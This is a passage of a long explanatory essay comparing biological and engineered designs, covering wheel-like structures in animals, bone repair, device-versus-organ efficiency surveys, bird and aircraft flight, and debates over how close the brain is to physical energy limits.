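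Gould was right about a solid disc of living tissue. But the limit is on how far molecules have to diffuse, and a large animal can keep that distance short. Oxygen enters human blood through a lung wall about a micrometre thick. In the placenta, a mother and a fetus exchange food, oxygen and waste although their blood vessels never join. In theory, a living wheel could have its own heart and blood, like a fetus, and feed through a thin layer next to the body's vessels.

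Such a wheel would still be very hard to build. The exchange surface would have to stay within a fraction of a millimetre of the body as it slid past. Other surfaces would have to bear the animal's weight, which would otherwise squeeze the vessels shut. The wheel would also need its own way to fight infection and remove waste. All of this would have to evolve before the wheel could turn for long, so evolution very probably cannot produce large living wheels, even if diffusion alone does not quite rule them out.

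### A wheel made of dead material

A wheel need not be made of living tissue, however. Diamond pointed out that animals already have claws, hair and scales with no blood supply, and asked why they should not have wheels of the same kind. He imagined a rat with retractable roller skates on its paws.

Cells could plausibly make such a skate. They would secrete a hard axle and a hard ring around it, separated by a layer of living cells. When those cells died or withdrew, they would leave a gap that let the ring turn freely. Engineers 3D print wheels already on their axles in much the same way, with removable material between the parts. Animals can do each step separately. Deer dissolve the bone at the base of their antlers until the antlers drop off, and the fluid in a knee lubricates it very well. Oysters secrete hard, sometimes nearly round pearls, which lie loose in a pocket of tissue and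 can turn slowly as they grow. A skate would need no motor, because the rat could push with its other legs.

Many clams, oysters and snails have a secreted part that they actively rotate. This part, the crystalline style, is a clear rod of protein and sugars, centimetres long in a large clam, that projects from a sac into the stomach. Nelson's *Recent Contributions to the Knowledge of the Crystalline Style of Lamellibranchs* describes how cilia, the tiny beating hairs that line the sac, spin the rod and push it slowly forwards. The rod's tip stirs the stomach, helps to separate food from sand, and dissolves to release digestive enzymes.

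The rod also winds in strings of food-laden mucus. Nelson quotes a biologist who compared this to a capstan. Vogel lists capstans among the devices that nature lacks at visible sizes, so the rod is at least one exception to his list. When Nelson fed mussels red dye, it formed a spiral band along the rod because the rod had been turning as it moved forward. Estimates of the rod's speed vary widely, and it is unclear whether it turns all the time or in bouts.

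The style avoids every problem in the building argument. It needs no blood because it is not alive. The cilia push on its surface without attaching to it, so its rotation cannot twist them. The sac supports it along its length in place of an axle, and adds new material as the tip wears away. Nelson estimated that an oyster can replace the whole rod in about fifteen minutes in summer, and other species take a few hours. The style disproves the general claim that animals cannot have freely rotating parts large enough to see, but it is soft and carries almost no load, so it doesn't prove that an animal could grow a wheel to stand on.

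The rod's likely history also suggests why wheels have not evolved. Some snails have a simpler version, a rope of mucus and waste that cilia turn in the same part of the gut. A soft rope is already useful, and each increase in firmness or enzyme content could improve it slightly, so selection could act in small steps. In this history, the rope was already rotating freely before it became a rod.

A skate would have to evolve in the other direction, from a fixed part that bears weight to a free one. A hard pad on a rat's foot grips the ground, and a loose pad would make the rat slip. The change might help on a smooth, open plain if the loose pad rolled well from the start, but in a wood or a field the rat would keep its skates folded away most of the time and still have to grow and carry them. The building argument explains why no animal has a large living wheel, but the absence of dead ones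 is due more to the terrain and the lack of useful intermediate steps.

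## What do growth and self-repair cost, and what do they buy?

If a rat grew a skate of dead horn, the skate could not heal when it cracked, but not every body part has to repair itself. Teeth, feathers and wood do without self-repair, although a skeleton that stops repairing itself eventually breaks. The need for self-repair is therefore not a general limit that prevents organisms from using the kinds of parts that engineers use.

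### How bone repairs itself

Ordinary activity causes many small cracks in bones. Taylor, Hazenberg and Lee (2007), in *Living with cracks*, describe a typical crack as a flat ellipse about 0.4 millimetres long and 0.1 millimetres wide. Each step can lengthen a crack slightly, which engineers call fatigue. *Microdamage Caused by Fatigue Loading in Human Cancellous Bone* reports that in spongy bone from the human spine, a little of this damage shortens the bone's remaining life far more than it reduces its stiffness. A bone can therefore be close to breaking while it is still almost as stiff as before.

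In laboratory tests, a small crack in bone grows by roughly a millionth of a millimetre at each end every time the bone is loaded, and often by more. At that rate, taking 5,000 steps a day on each leg would lengthen a crack by 0.01 millimetres a day (2 × 5,000 × 0.000001), taking it from 0.1 to 0.4 millimetres in a month. This is only a rough estimate, because laboratory loads can be heavier than those of walking, and the growth rate depends very strongly on the load. Nalla, Kruzic and colleagues (2004) measured growth rates spanning five orders of magnitude in larger cracks in human bone.

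Most cracks in bone stop before they become dangerous. Much of an adult's compact bone consists of osteons, which are cylinders of layered bone around a blood vessel. A crack that reaches the edge of an osteon usually slows down or stops. *Self-Repair of Rat Cortical Bone Microdamage after Fatigue Loading In Vivo* reports that cracks shorter than 0.1 millimetres may stop at these edges, while those longer than 0.4 millimetres pass through. The body has to find and remove the cracks that keep growing.

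Bone finds cracks through cells called osteocytes, which live in small cavities throughout it and touch one another through thin extensions. When a load makes the two faces of a crack slide past each other, they can cut these extensions like scissors, and a longer crack cuts more of them. Osteocytes near cracks also die. *Impact of the host response and osteoblast lineage cells on periodontal disease* describes their death as a key trigger for repair, though researchers are still working out which signals pass between the damaged cells and those that make the repair.

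Next, cells called osteoclasts dissolve the damaged bone with acid and an enzyme. In compact bone they dig a tunnel. Taylor and colleagues give its width as 0.2 millimetres, while Weinkamer, Eberl and Fratzl (2019) give 0.3 in *Mechanoregulation of Bone Remodeling and Healing as Inspiration for Self-Repair in Materials*. The tunnel advances about 0.04 millimetres a day, so it passes a typical crack in ten days. Other cells, called osteoblasts, follow and fill the tunnel with new bone, leaving a channel for a blood vessel and completing a new osteon.

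Refilling takes much longer than removal. *Impact of the host response* gives about three weeks for removal and three to four months for refilling, while *Age Related Osteoporosis* gives four to six months for refilling. *A Multidisciplinary Journey towards Bone Tissue Engineering* puts the whole cycle at around 120 days in compact bone and 200 in spongy bone. Many of these small repairs go on at once. An adult replaces about 10 per cent of the skeleton each year, according to *Modulation of Osteoclast Interactions with Orthopaedic Biomaterials*, and Weinkamer and colleagues give 20 per cent for spongy bone.

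Taylor and colleagues cite direct evidence that bones need this process. When researchers suppress it with drugs or genetic changes, bones still form and grow, but they later break under normal loads.

### What the repair costs

The body repairs bone by first removing some of it, then filling the hole. *Microdamage Repair and Remodeling Requires Mechanical Loading* describes how this removal can raise the stress on the remaining bone, which then cracks faster and needs more repair. Hard training can also cause cracks faster than cells can mend them. Most bone injuries in racehorses come from material fatigue, and *A mathematical model of metacarpal subchondral bone adaptation, microdamage and repair* describes cracks that eventually overwhelm the repair process.

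Bone repair gets worse with age. Osteoblasts often put back less bone than osteoclasts remove, and *Senescence-driven osteonecrosis of the femoral head in the elderly* adds that the repair cells become poor at finding cracks, which can then join up. Doctors commonly treat bone loss with drugs that slow osteoclasts. Weinkamer and colleagues call this an ambivalent response, since it preserves bone by shutting down part of the repair mechanism.

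Blood vessels and cells take up about 5 per cent of the volume of even healthy compact bone. They allow bone to repair itself, so the skeleton can be thinner and lighter than one that had to last a lifetime without repair. The same cells also adjust bones to their loads. When people take up tennis, the bones thicken only in the racket arm. One author remarks in Taylor and colleagues' article that he would keep his own bones even if someone offered him a set in modern materials. That preference is reasonable, although a titanium bone would seldom need repair.

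### Parts that cannot repair themselves

The cells that make tooth enamel die by the time the tooth comes through the gum. Saliva can put mineral back into enamel that acid has started to dissolve, but it cannot rebuild a chipped corner. A broken feather stays broken until the bird sheds it. Most birds replace a few flight feathers at a time and fly with gaps in their wings, but ducks drop all of theirs together and cannot fly for several weeks.

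Locusts cannot mend their wing membranes either. According to *Veins Improve Fracture Toughness of Insect Wings*, a migrating desert locust may fly for days over several thousand kilometres and bend its wings millions of times, so the wings have to stop cracks from spreading, which their veins help them do. *Wound Healing in Butterfly Pupal Wing Tissues* explains that insects can repair their outer skeleton where living skin cells lie underneath, because those cells can deposit more material. The wing membrane lacks such cells once the adult has emerged.

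An air bubble can block one of the dead pipes that carry a tree's water. Water flows round the blockage through neighbouring pipes, and the tree grows new pipes every year. Oaks depend heavily on these new pipes because the newest ring of wood carries most of their water.

Human red blood cells are alive in most senses, but they have no nucleus and cannot make new proteins. They last about 120 days. An adult has roughly 25 trillion of them, so the bone marrow has to make about 2.4 million per second to replace them (25 trillion divided by the 10.4 million seconds in 120 days).

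Animals can also discard a damaged part that could have healed. A house centipede with an injured leg bites it off within minutes. *Explosive regeneration and anamorphic development of legs in the house centipede* reports that the animal can grow another if it lost the leg early enough.

Sharks and elephants both replace teeth that wear out, but an elephant eventually runs out. A shark's new teeth form in rows inside the jaw and move forward as the front ones fall out. Some species replace a front tooth every week or two throughout life. An elephant has six chewing teeth in succession on each side of each jaw, 24 in all. Each new tooth pushes forward from the back while the old one breaks up at the front. The last set usually wears out after the age of sixty, and the elephant then starves.

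The difference is probably due partly to how the teeth work. A shark's tooth has to pierce flesh, so a new one is useful as soon as it is upright in the jaw. An elephant's tooth can weigh several kilograms and has to grind against the one opposite. A seventh set would also lead to few extra offspring, because most wild elephants die before they have used up the sixth.

Some parts last long enough without being replaced. The centre of the eye's lens forms before birth from cells that lose their nuclei. The body never replaces it, but it usually stays clear for decades before a cataract clouds it.

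A body part needs to repair itself only if it would otherwise fail while the organism still needs it and the organism cannot replace it in time. A thigh bone meets both conditions, unlike a feather. So metal's inability to heal does not by itself explain why animals lack metal claws. If animals could make the metal, they could shed and regrow metal claws like ordinary ones.

### Inspection and spare parts

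Engineers follow much the same rule. An aircraft's body stretches slightly each time the crew pressurises the cabin, and cracks gradually form in the metal. Taylor and colleagues compare bone to this kind of structure, which airlines keep safe by looking for cracks and repairing or replacing the material. Engineers estimate how long a crack takes to grow from the smallest size an inspector can find to a dangerous size, and usually plan at least two inspections in that time. If that growth takes 20,000 flights, for example, they might inspect the part every 10,000.

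A new aircraft part is at full strength as soon as a mechanic fits it, while a healing bone stays in use for months with a hole in it. But the aircraft has to stop flying while people inspect it, and the part has to come from a factory. An albatross far out at sea has no inspectors or spare parts, so its body has to detect damage and do most of the repairs as it flies. Weinkamer and colleagues discuss bone as a model for synthetic materials that would respond to their own damage, which would be most useful where people can't easily reach a part to replace it.

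### How devices compare with organs

A growing organism also makes its parts without a factory. To find out how much this and other features of biology are worth, the AI researcher Paul Christiano compared several devices with the organs or organisms that do similar jobs. In his informal survey, devices typically needed 100 to 1,000 times as much energy or mass for the same performance, and the cost of making them was worse by a further factor of 100 to 10,000. Converted from powers of ten, his results were:

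| Device or task | Measure | Compared with biology |
|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine | Energy used | 1,000 times worse |
| Artificial heart | Energy used | 10 to 100 times worse |
| Solar panel | Share of sunlight captured | 10 times better |
| Solar panel | Time to repay the cost of making it | 10,000 times worse |
| Plant that stores energy as fuel | Time to repay the cost of making it | 100 times worse |
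| V100 computer chip | Calculations per unit of energy | 10 to 100 times worse |
| V100 computer chip | Energy to make it | 10,000 times worse |
| Light sensor | Performance for the power used | 1,000 to 10,000 times worse |
| Locomotion | Energy used | 100 times worse |

The table's entries span five orders of magnitude, with solar panels at both ends, so they do not support Christiano's view that the gap is surprisingly consistent. He gives no calculation for locomotion. He notes that for many organs, an artificial version a hundred times less efficient would be unworkable, so nobody has tried to build one. The survey therefore probably misses some of the cases where biology's advantage is largest. It also leaves out jobs that no organ does, such as sending radio signals.

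The two medical entries depend on rough guesses. Kidneys are among the most active organs and use 6 or 7 watts, but Christiano estimated half a watt because they make up about 0.5 per cent of the body's weight. He put the dialysis machine's average at 170 watts, which is about 26 times what the kidneys use, rather than about 340 times. But a normal course of dialysis clears waste only about a tenth as fast as healthy kidneys do, so the machine uses roughly 260 times as much energy to clear the same amount. The heart uses about 7 watts, rather than the 2.5 he assumed. Modern implanted pumps that assist the heart's main chamber run on about 5 watts, so their energy use is now close to the heart's.

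A larger problem is that Christiano estimated the energy used to manufacture most devices from their price, at 5 US cents per kilowatt-hour. A chip that costs $3,000 to make then counts as 60,000 kilowatt-hours. A chip factory uses something like 1,000 or 2,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity to process a wafer, which holds about sixty chips as large as the V100, so each chip takes a few tens of kilowatt-hours. That figure leaves out the memory, the raw materials and the building of the factory, but most of the price pays for people, machines and profit. Christiano accepted that his conversion might favor evolution by a factor of ten, and for chips the factor could be much larger.

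His method also favored growth, because he counted the energy stored in an organ's fat and protein, plus only a small allowance for assembly. By that method, a 60-kilogram body takes about 100 kilowatt-hours to build. But a child eats around 13,000 kilowatt-hours of food by the age of eighteen, mostly to stay alive, whereas a car does not need to be kept running while it is being built. Counting all of that food as manufacturing energy would reduce biology's advantage by two orders of magnitude, though this would be unfair because a child does more than grow.

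### Solar panels with newer figures

The survey's prices are also out of date, which can matter a lot. For example, Christiano assumed that a large solar installation cost $1 per watt. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, repaying that takes 20,000 hours of full sun, or 4,000 days at five such hours a day. He compared this with water plants that double their mass in half a day, which is 8,000 times faster.

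Researchers have now measured the energy used to make and install solar panels, so the comparison no longer needs a conversion from price. A typical system generates that much energy in about a year, depending on how sunny the place is. The fastest-growing flowering plant known, a tiny duckweed, doubles in about 1.2 days, so the panels take about 300 times as long. Even with Christiano's half-day doubling time, the ratio would be 730, which is closer to three orders of magnitude than four.

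Falling prices lead to a similar answer. Panels now sell for about 10 cents per watt before installation, a price they repay in 400 days by Christiano's method. Duckweed is still much faster, at least in warm, well-lit water with plenty of nutrients. But a panel produces electricity, and does so for 25 years or more.

Growth saves the most energy when the product has a lot of fine structure. Living tissue contains roughly 1 kilowatt-hour of energy per kilogram, and by Christiano's figures, making industrial materials takes between 1 and 20. Growth therefore saves at most a factor of twenty for a plain block of material. It can save far more for an eye or a leaf, because the cells make the fine parts where they are needed, with no separate assembly. But growth is slow. A factory can assemble a car in about a day, while a horse takes four or five years to reach full size.

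The survey influenced a well-known 2020 forecast of AI progress by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, who estimated how much computation an AI would need to match a human. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Cotra compared evolved systems with designed ones, and AI with animals, and assumed that an AI would need ten times as much computation as a brain. If training costs rose in proportion, the better algorithms and cheaper chips Cotra expected would make up for that increase in about four years. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026) said that the forecast's central date, around the 2050s, no longer seems plausible. The tenfold assumption could explain only a small part of such an error.

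### An albatross and a Boeing 747

Flight allows a more careful comparison, because people have measured both animals and aircraft. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) covers two animals and nine machines. It gives the distance each can travel per unit of energy, and that distance multiplied by the total mass moved, including its own. Five of the eleven are below.

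| Flyer | Mass × distance per unit of energy (kg·m/J) | Distance per unit of energy (m/kJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Wandering albatross | 1.4–3.0 | 240 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.39–0.83 | 0.0021 |
| *Gossamer Albatross*, a pedal-powered aircraft | 0.19–0.46 | 2–4.6 |
| *Spirit of Butts' Farm*, a model aircraft | 0.086–0.16 | 32 |
| Monarch butterfly | 0.065–0.36 | 100,000–600,000 |

*Flights of wonder*, a post announcing the results, concluded that "Evolution mostly won." With mass included, the albatross is about two to eight times better than the 747, and the 747 is better than the butterfly. On distance alone, the butterfly is 3,000 to 20,000 times better than the best machine, a model aircraft that crossed the Atlantic on a gallon of fuel.

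Most of the butterfly's huge lead on distance alone comes from being light. It weighs around half a gram, while the model aircraft weighs several kilograms. When mass is included, the butterfly's middle estimate is 0.21 and the model's is 0.12, so the butterfly is less than twice as good.

The albatross's lead needs a different explanation, which starts with how flight uses energy. *Planes II*, a chapter on the physics of flying, treats the force needed to keep a plane or bird moving as the sum of two parts:

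F = ½c_dρA_pv² + ½(mg)²/(ρv²A_s)

The first part is ordinary air resistance, which depends on the flyer's shape (c_d), the density of the air (ρ), the flyer's frontal area (A_p) and its speed (v). The second part is the drag from pushing air downwards to stay up, which depends on the flyer's weight (mg) and the area of air it pushes down (A_s), roughly the square of the wingspan. As speed increases, the first part rises and the second falls, and their total is smallest when they are equal. At that speed the force is mg√(c_dA_p/A_s), so the force per unit of weight depends only on shape.

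To keep flying level, a 747 needs thrust of about one-eighteenth of its weight, and an albatross about one-twentieth. Jet engines turn roughly a third of their fuel's energy into useful work, so the 747 should achieve 18 × ⅓ ÷ 9.8, or 0.61 kg·m/J, exactly the middle of AI Impacts' range. (The range is wide because Fernandez (2020) had figures for the plane's fuel use per kilometre but not its weight at the time, and allowed for anything from an empty plane to a full one.) An albatross flapping through still air with muscles that are 25 per cent efficient should achieve 20 × ¼ ÷ 9.8, or 0.51 kg·m/J, so on this estimate the bird and the airliner are about equal.

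The real albatross does several times better because it takes energy from the wind, which AI Impacts did not count. AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of wandering albatross flight* (2020) uses the birds' average ground speed, 12 metres a second, and notes that this speed depends on the wind. Maywar, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Differential impacts of wind and waves on albatross flight performance*, study two ways the birds get this energy. They climb and dive between slower air near the water and faster air above it, and they ride the air that rises over waves.

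Aircraft can use free energy too. AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022) gives a solar-powered drone a score of 111.7 kg·m/J, at least 37 times the albatross's. But that score divides a 56,000-kilometre flight by the energy in a single battery charge, although the sun recharged the batteries every day. The page gives the flight's length as 26 days, but it quotes an army statement that gives 1,500 hours, or 62 days. If the drone used one full charge each night, its score falls to 111.7 ÷ 62, or 1.8. Counting the sunlight it used directly during the day would lower the score further, to no better than the albatross's and perhaps worse.

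Hummingbirds and small helicopters are also close in hovering efficiency. Grant reports in *Hummingbirds Out-hover Helicopters* that the best hummingbird hovers a little over 20 per cent more efficiently than a 16-gram military helicopter drone. None of these flight results shows a gap near the hundredfold one that Christiano's survey gives for locomotion.

### Speed, power and load

A 747 cruises at about 250 metres a second, between ten and nineteen times as fast as an albatross. Both need about the same force per kilogram of weight, so the 747 needs far more power per kilogram. A cruising 747 needs 200,000 newtons of thrust, by the figures in *Planes II*, which at that speed takes 50 megawatts, or 138 watts per kilogram of aircraft. An albatross in still air would need about 7 watts per kilogram. A bird with a fifth of its weight in flight muscle would need 690 watts from each kilogram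 of muscle to match the 747's power per kilogram, several times what flight muscle can sustain.

The engines deliver that power because they burn fuel at temperatures that would destroy any tissue. Living things therefore can't grow such engines, which explains much of the airliner's lead in speed. The higher speed takes little extra energy per kilometre because the plane flies in the thin air at high altitude, close to its most efficient speed.

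Stronger materials also let the plane carry more. An 8-kilogram albatross enlarged 19.5 times, to the wingspan of a 747, would weigh 59 tonnes (8 kilograms × 19.5³). A full 747 weighs 363 tonnes, and about a third of that can be cargo.

Animals often use energy more efficiently than machines because a wasteful animal goes hungry, whereas an airline can buy more fuel if its passengers will pay to arrive sooner. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* similarly argues that evolution tends to produce complicated, efficient designs even where a simple, inefficient one would suit people well. The first aeroplanes were much less efficient than birds, but they could carry people.

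Engineering therefore outperforms biology in speed, power and load, and building constraints can explain a good part of the difference. It is doubtful that engineering does better on the energy needed to move a kilogram through the air, where any advantage is small, and it does not outperform biology on the cost of making something as intricate as a leaf. These comparisons are weak evidence about what either could achieve because, as AI Impacts points out, nobody designed the 747 purely to save energy, and an albatross's body has many functions besides flying.

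## Which limits on the brain's hardware come from how it is built?

An adult human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts. Cells build it in salt water, inside a living animal. Having to grow the wiring and send signals through salt water limits what cells can build. Scarce food, a narrow birth canal and the need for cooling also limit the brain, but not because of how it is built. Cells could build a larger brain, or one that uses more energy, if the animal could support it.

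### Signals in salt water

A neuron sends signals along its axon, a thin fibre that can be more than a metre long. The fluid inside conducts electricity through the movement of ions, and the membrane around it leaks. Stony Brook University's *Conduction of Action Potentials along Axons* describes this with mathematics first used for transatlantic telegraph cables. If r_m is the resistance of the membrane around a unit length of axon, and r_a is the resistance of the fluid inside that length, a steady voltage falls to 37 per cent of its starting value over the distance

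λ = √(r_m/r_a)

In a typical axon, about 95 per cent of the voltage is gone within 1 or 2 millimetres, so λ is around half a millimetre.

Neurons make up for this with a "booster system" (Purves, Augustine and Fitzpatrick 2001, *Electrical Potentials Across Nerve Cell Membranes*). Pumps in the membrane use ATP to keep sodium ions more concentrated outside the cell than inside. When the voltage at one point rises past a threshold, protein channels open and sodium rushes in, which raises the voltage much further. The current spreads along the axon and pushes the next stretch past its threshold. The signal arrives at full strength, but rebuilding it along the way takes time. The fastest axons carry impulses at roughly 100 metres a second, while a signal in a metal cable travels at more than half the speed of light, over a million times as fast.

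Doubling an axon's width halves r_m and quarters r_a, so λ grows only by a factor of √2, or about 41 per cent. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* reports a gain in speed of about 40 per cent for twice the energy. The axons that trigger a squid's escape are up to a millimetre wide, but no brain has room for many that size. Vertebrates instead wrap their fast axons in myelin, a fatty insulation with gaps, and the impulse needs boosting only at the gaps.

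Axons can't be very thin. Heat makes ion channels open at random, and in a thin axon a single opening can start a false impulse. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his collaborators calculated that axons become too noisy to work when they are as thin as 150 to 200 nanometres. They estimated that the brain's thinnest axons already produce about six false impulses a second. Stiffer channels would open by accident less often, but opening them would take more energy. By comparison, the narrowest copper wires on a chip are less than 20 nanometres wide.

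### Bacteria that grow wires

No organism is known to grow copper wire, but cable bacteria grow wires of another kind. They live in mud as filaments thousands of cells long. Cells deep in the mud take electrons from sulfide, and cells near the surface pass them to oxygen, so a current has to run along the filament.

In *A highly conductive fibre network enables centimetre-scale electron transport*, Meysman, Cornelissen and colleagues (2019) laid single filaments across metal contacts and measured this current over up to 10.1 millimetres, or more than 2,000 cells. The current stopped when they cut the filament. About sixty fibres run the length of each filament, and a sheath of these fibres kept conducting for weeks in a vacuum. Ions could hardly have moved without water, so the fibres must carry electrons.

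The table's range for marine fibres comes from *The organo-metal-like nature of long-range conduction in cable bacteria*, and its freshwater figure comes from *Long-distance electron transport in multicellular freshwater cable bacteria*.

| Material | Conductivity (siemens per centimetre) |
|---|---|
| Copper | 600,000 |
| Fibre from marine cable bacteria | 2–564, median 27 |
| Fibre from freshwater cable bacteria | 0.1 |
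| Iron-bearing protein chains from other bacteria | under 0.05 |
| Salty body fluid | about 0.015 |

Copper conducts about 1,000 times as well as the best fibre and 22,000 times as well as the median one. Meysman and colleagues call the fibres comparable to household copper wiring in the current carried per square metre of cross-section. For copper, that figure depends on how much current people choose to send through it, which is far less than it could carry for the same loss of voltage.

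Biologists at first thought the conductor was protein. *Efficient long-range conduction in cable bacteria through nickel protein wires* described a nickel-containing protein core inside an insulating protein shell. Newer imaging, reported in The Debrief's *Scientists Discover Bacteria Growing Microscopic "Electrical Wires" With Extraordinary Conductivity*, showed about eleven ribbons in each fibre, each 1.4 nanometres wide and made of nickel atoms joined by sulfur-containing organic molecules. If the ribbons carry all the current, each must have a conductivity of 150 to 15,000 siemens per centimetre, but nobody has yet measured a single ribbon. Russell, Zwijnenburg and colleagues (2026), in *Model Structures and Electron Transfer Properties of Conductive Nickel-Organic Nanoribbons*, calculated that some plausible ways of stacking the molecules would let a charge spread over several of them,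 which would help explain why the fibres conduct so well.

A fibre like this could in principle help a neuron. If the core of an axon conducted as well as the median marine fibre, it would conduct 1,800 times better than salt water (27 ÷ 0.015), and λ would be 42 times as long (√1,800), or about 2 centimetres. But the neuron would need to convert ion currents into electron currents at one end and back again at the other. Brains are also wet and need a constant supply of oxygen, and the fibres lose their conductivity within hours or days in air, although they last for months in nitrogen, according to *Pullulan Coating Preserves High Conductivity in Cable Bacteria Wires* (Gerzhik, Pankratov and colleagues, 2026). Coating them with pullulan, a substance made by a fungus, slowed the loss tenfold.

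Cells can grow a wire that carries electrons, as cable bacteria do. Brains seem unable to evolve one, however, because a neuron would gain nothing from a fibre without converters at its ends, or from converters without a fibre. That judgement could change, because nobody knows how the bacteria make the ribbons, and the chemistry may work only without oxygen.

### Wiring that grows

An embryo would still have to put better wires in place. The tip of a growing axon crawls between other cells, and chemicals on and around those cells attract or repel it. The axons that will run down a person's leg start growing towards their muscles when the embryo is about a centimetre long. They reach the muscles while the distance is still tiny, then lengthen as the leg grows.

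Genes set the rules for this process but do not specify each connection, and chance affects many of the connections that form. No two human brains have the same wiring. The worm *C. elegans* usually has exactly 302 neurons, but even genetically identical worms differ in many of their weaker connections.

A surgeon can't replace a damaged piece of brain with the same piece from a donor, because the cut axons in both the donor tissue and the patient's brain would have to connect to the right neurons. Surgeons have transplanted neurons into people with Parkinson's disease, with mixed results, but those cells mainly have to release dopamine into one region, not reproduce a circuit.

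A brain can't be safely shut down for maintenance at normal body temperature. People lose consciousness about ten seconds after blood stops reaching the brain, and lasting damage begins within minutes. Cooling delays this damage, so for some operations on the aorta, surgeons cool the patient to around 18 °C and stop the circulation for up to about half an hour. The brain's electrical activity stops, and patients usually wake with their memories intact.

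Some patterns in brain growth aren't building constraints, even though they look like them. In most mammals, neurons get bigger and more spread out as brains get larger. The neuroscientist Jon Kaas and his colleagues found that in primates they hardly do. According to Scientific American, a rodent with 100 billion neurons, the number it gives for humans, would need a 45-kilogram brain. Someone who had studied only rodents might have concluded that no animal could have that many neurons.

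### Food, birth and heat

The brain's twenty watts come to about 400 kilocalories a day, which most people can spare more easily than their ancestors could. Babies have less to spare, since a newborn's brain takes 65 per cent of the energy its body uses at rest.

The birth canal limits how large a baby's brain can be at birth. But a wider pelvis is possible, with some disadvantage to the mother, and the brain can keep growing after birth. A human brain more than triples in weight after birth.

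The AI writer Jacob Cannell gives cooling a larger role. In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), he calculates that without active cooling, a brain giving off 10 watts through 0.01 square metres of surface would get hot enough to boil the blood, assuming it could lose heat only by radiation. But a ball with the volume he gives, 1,000 cubic centimetres, has nearly five times that surface, and could radiate 10 watts into empty space with its surface at −27 °C. Brains also lose most of their heat to blood. About 750 millilitres flow through the brain each minute, and 20 watts of heat warms that blood by less than half a degree. For a brain of this size, food seems to be a tighter limit than heat.

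In 2023 the forum writer Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel announced a prize in the post *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*. One commenter imagined brains grown in vats and tended by robots, which could be far larger than any animal could carry and use coolant at 1 °C. Cannell replied that they would take too long to train. The example still helps separate limits that come from an animal's way of life, such as size and temperature, from limits that come from how the brain is built. Neurons in a vat would still signal with ions and have to grow their connections.

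### Is the brain close to the limits of energy efficiency?

Cannell mainly argues that the brain's energy efficiency is within about one order of magnitude of what is practical for a computer of its kind. Eliezer Yudkowsky had claimed that the brain is about six orders of magnitude less efficient than thermodynamics allows.

Cannell starts from the Landauer limit, the least heat that erasing one bit of information can release. At body temperature, it is about 0.02 electronvolts, or 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A switch that used so little energy would be wrong nearly half the time, so he allows 0.1 electronvolts for a rough signal and 1 electronvolt for a reliable one.

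He then treats a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long. Each tile copies the bit from the one before and uses that energy every time. A reliable wire would need about 10⁻¹⁹ joules per bit per nanometre. If the brain has a billion metres of wiring (10¹⁸ nanometres) and each stretch carries 10 bits a second, the wiring needs 10¹⁸ × 10 × 10⁻¹⁹ = 1 watt.

The synapses, where one neuron acts on another, also need energy. Cannell treats each as multiplying an incoming signal by a weight. If moving charges represent the result, their number varies at random by about its square root. For 100,000 charges, the variation is about 316, or one part in 316, which gives roughly 8-bit precision. At 0.1 electronvolts per charge and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ multiplications a second, the synapses need between 0.16 and 1.6 watts. Wires and synapses together need 1 to 3 watts, compared with the 10 watts he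 allows for the whole brain.

Cannell also thinks the brain is slow mainly because speed takes energy. Electronic switches at the brain's low voltages could operate a thousand times as often, but a brain made of them would then use 10 kilowatts. If so, an animal with electronic neurons and an ordinary diet would still have to fire them slowly, so part of the brain's slowness comes from its food supply. Faster wires would still deliver each impulse sooner, even if the neurons fired no more often.

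The brain also saves energy by storing each weight at the synapse that uses it. By Cannell's figures, a graphics chip that fetched 10¹⁵ bits of weights from memory 3 centimetres away would use 3,000 joules each time, or 300 kilowatts if it did this a hundred times a second. A chip can use less energy per copy by running many copies of a network together, so that each weight it fetches serves all of them.

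### Objections to Cannell's argument

In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, the pseudonymous DaemonicSigil (2023) objected that physics sets no minimum energy for moving a bit. A hard drive drifting through space, for example, carries its data any distance without using energy. DaemonicSigil also argued that the brain doesn't have to multiply with thousands of charges, since a digital 8-bit multiplication could in principle take less than 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 in Cannell's estimate. Cannell answered that energies this low would require reversible computers, which recover the energy they use and which nobody knows how to make practical. He agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation".

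In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023), the physicist Steven Byrnes argues that the tile model fails for conventional wires too, because the voltage along a short wire rises everywhere almost at once and nothing copies a bit from one nanometre to the next. Chips lose energy because each wire has to be charged to the roughly 500 millivolts that a transistor needs, although 0.7 millivolts would be enough to send the signal. The loss grows with the square of the voltage, so it is about 500,000 times larger than the signal requires. Cannell had taken the match between his formula and real chips as support for the tile model, but Byrnes's formula gives a similar result for those chips. Byrnes describes several kinds of low-voltage switch that could close the gap, but doubts that any will reach commercial chips soon.

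Another contestant checked the supposed minimum against a real coaxial cable. With a 1-watt input, 100 metres of the cable would lose 0.906 watts as heat and could carry up to 160 billion bits a second. That is about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), less than a hundredth of Cannell's lower figure of 10. The cable is nearly 3 centimetres thick and would be no use in a brain, but it shows that the supposed minimum does not hold for all wires. In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, Gietelink Oldenziel, who had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view, wrote that he had become much more sceptical and thought the tile model was probably invalid.

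The number of molecules each signal takes is the hardest biological fact for Cannell to explain. A commenter in the prize discussion pointed out that passing one impulse across a synapse takes about 10,000 molecules, and that the cell must then pump thousands of ions back across its membrane. Cannell replied that a synapse also has to store and adjust a weight, which requires precision, but the commenter did not think this explained the numbers. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), the physicist Jess Riedel also considers it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near Landauer's limit.

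Laughlin's work on noise explains some of the excess. Each ion channel opens at random, so a neuron needs many of them to send a reliable signal. The brain may therefore be quite efficient for a machine made of ion channels and still use far more energy than the same computation would need in a better material. Cannell does not rule this out, because his estimate for the synapses assumes that a brain must multiply with large numbers of noisy charges.

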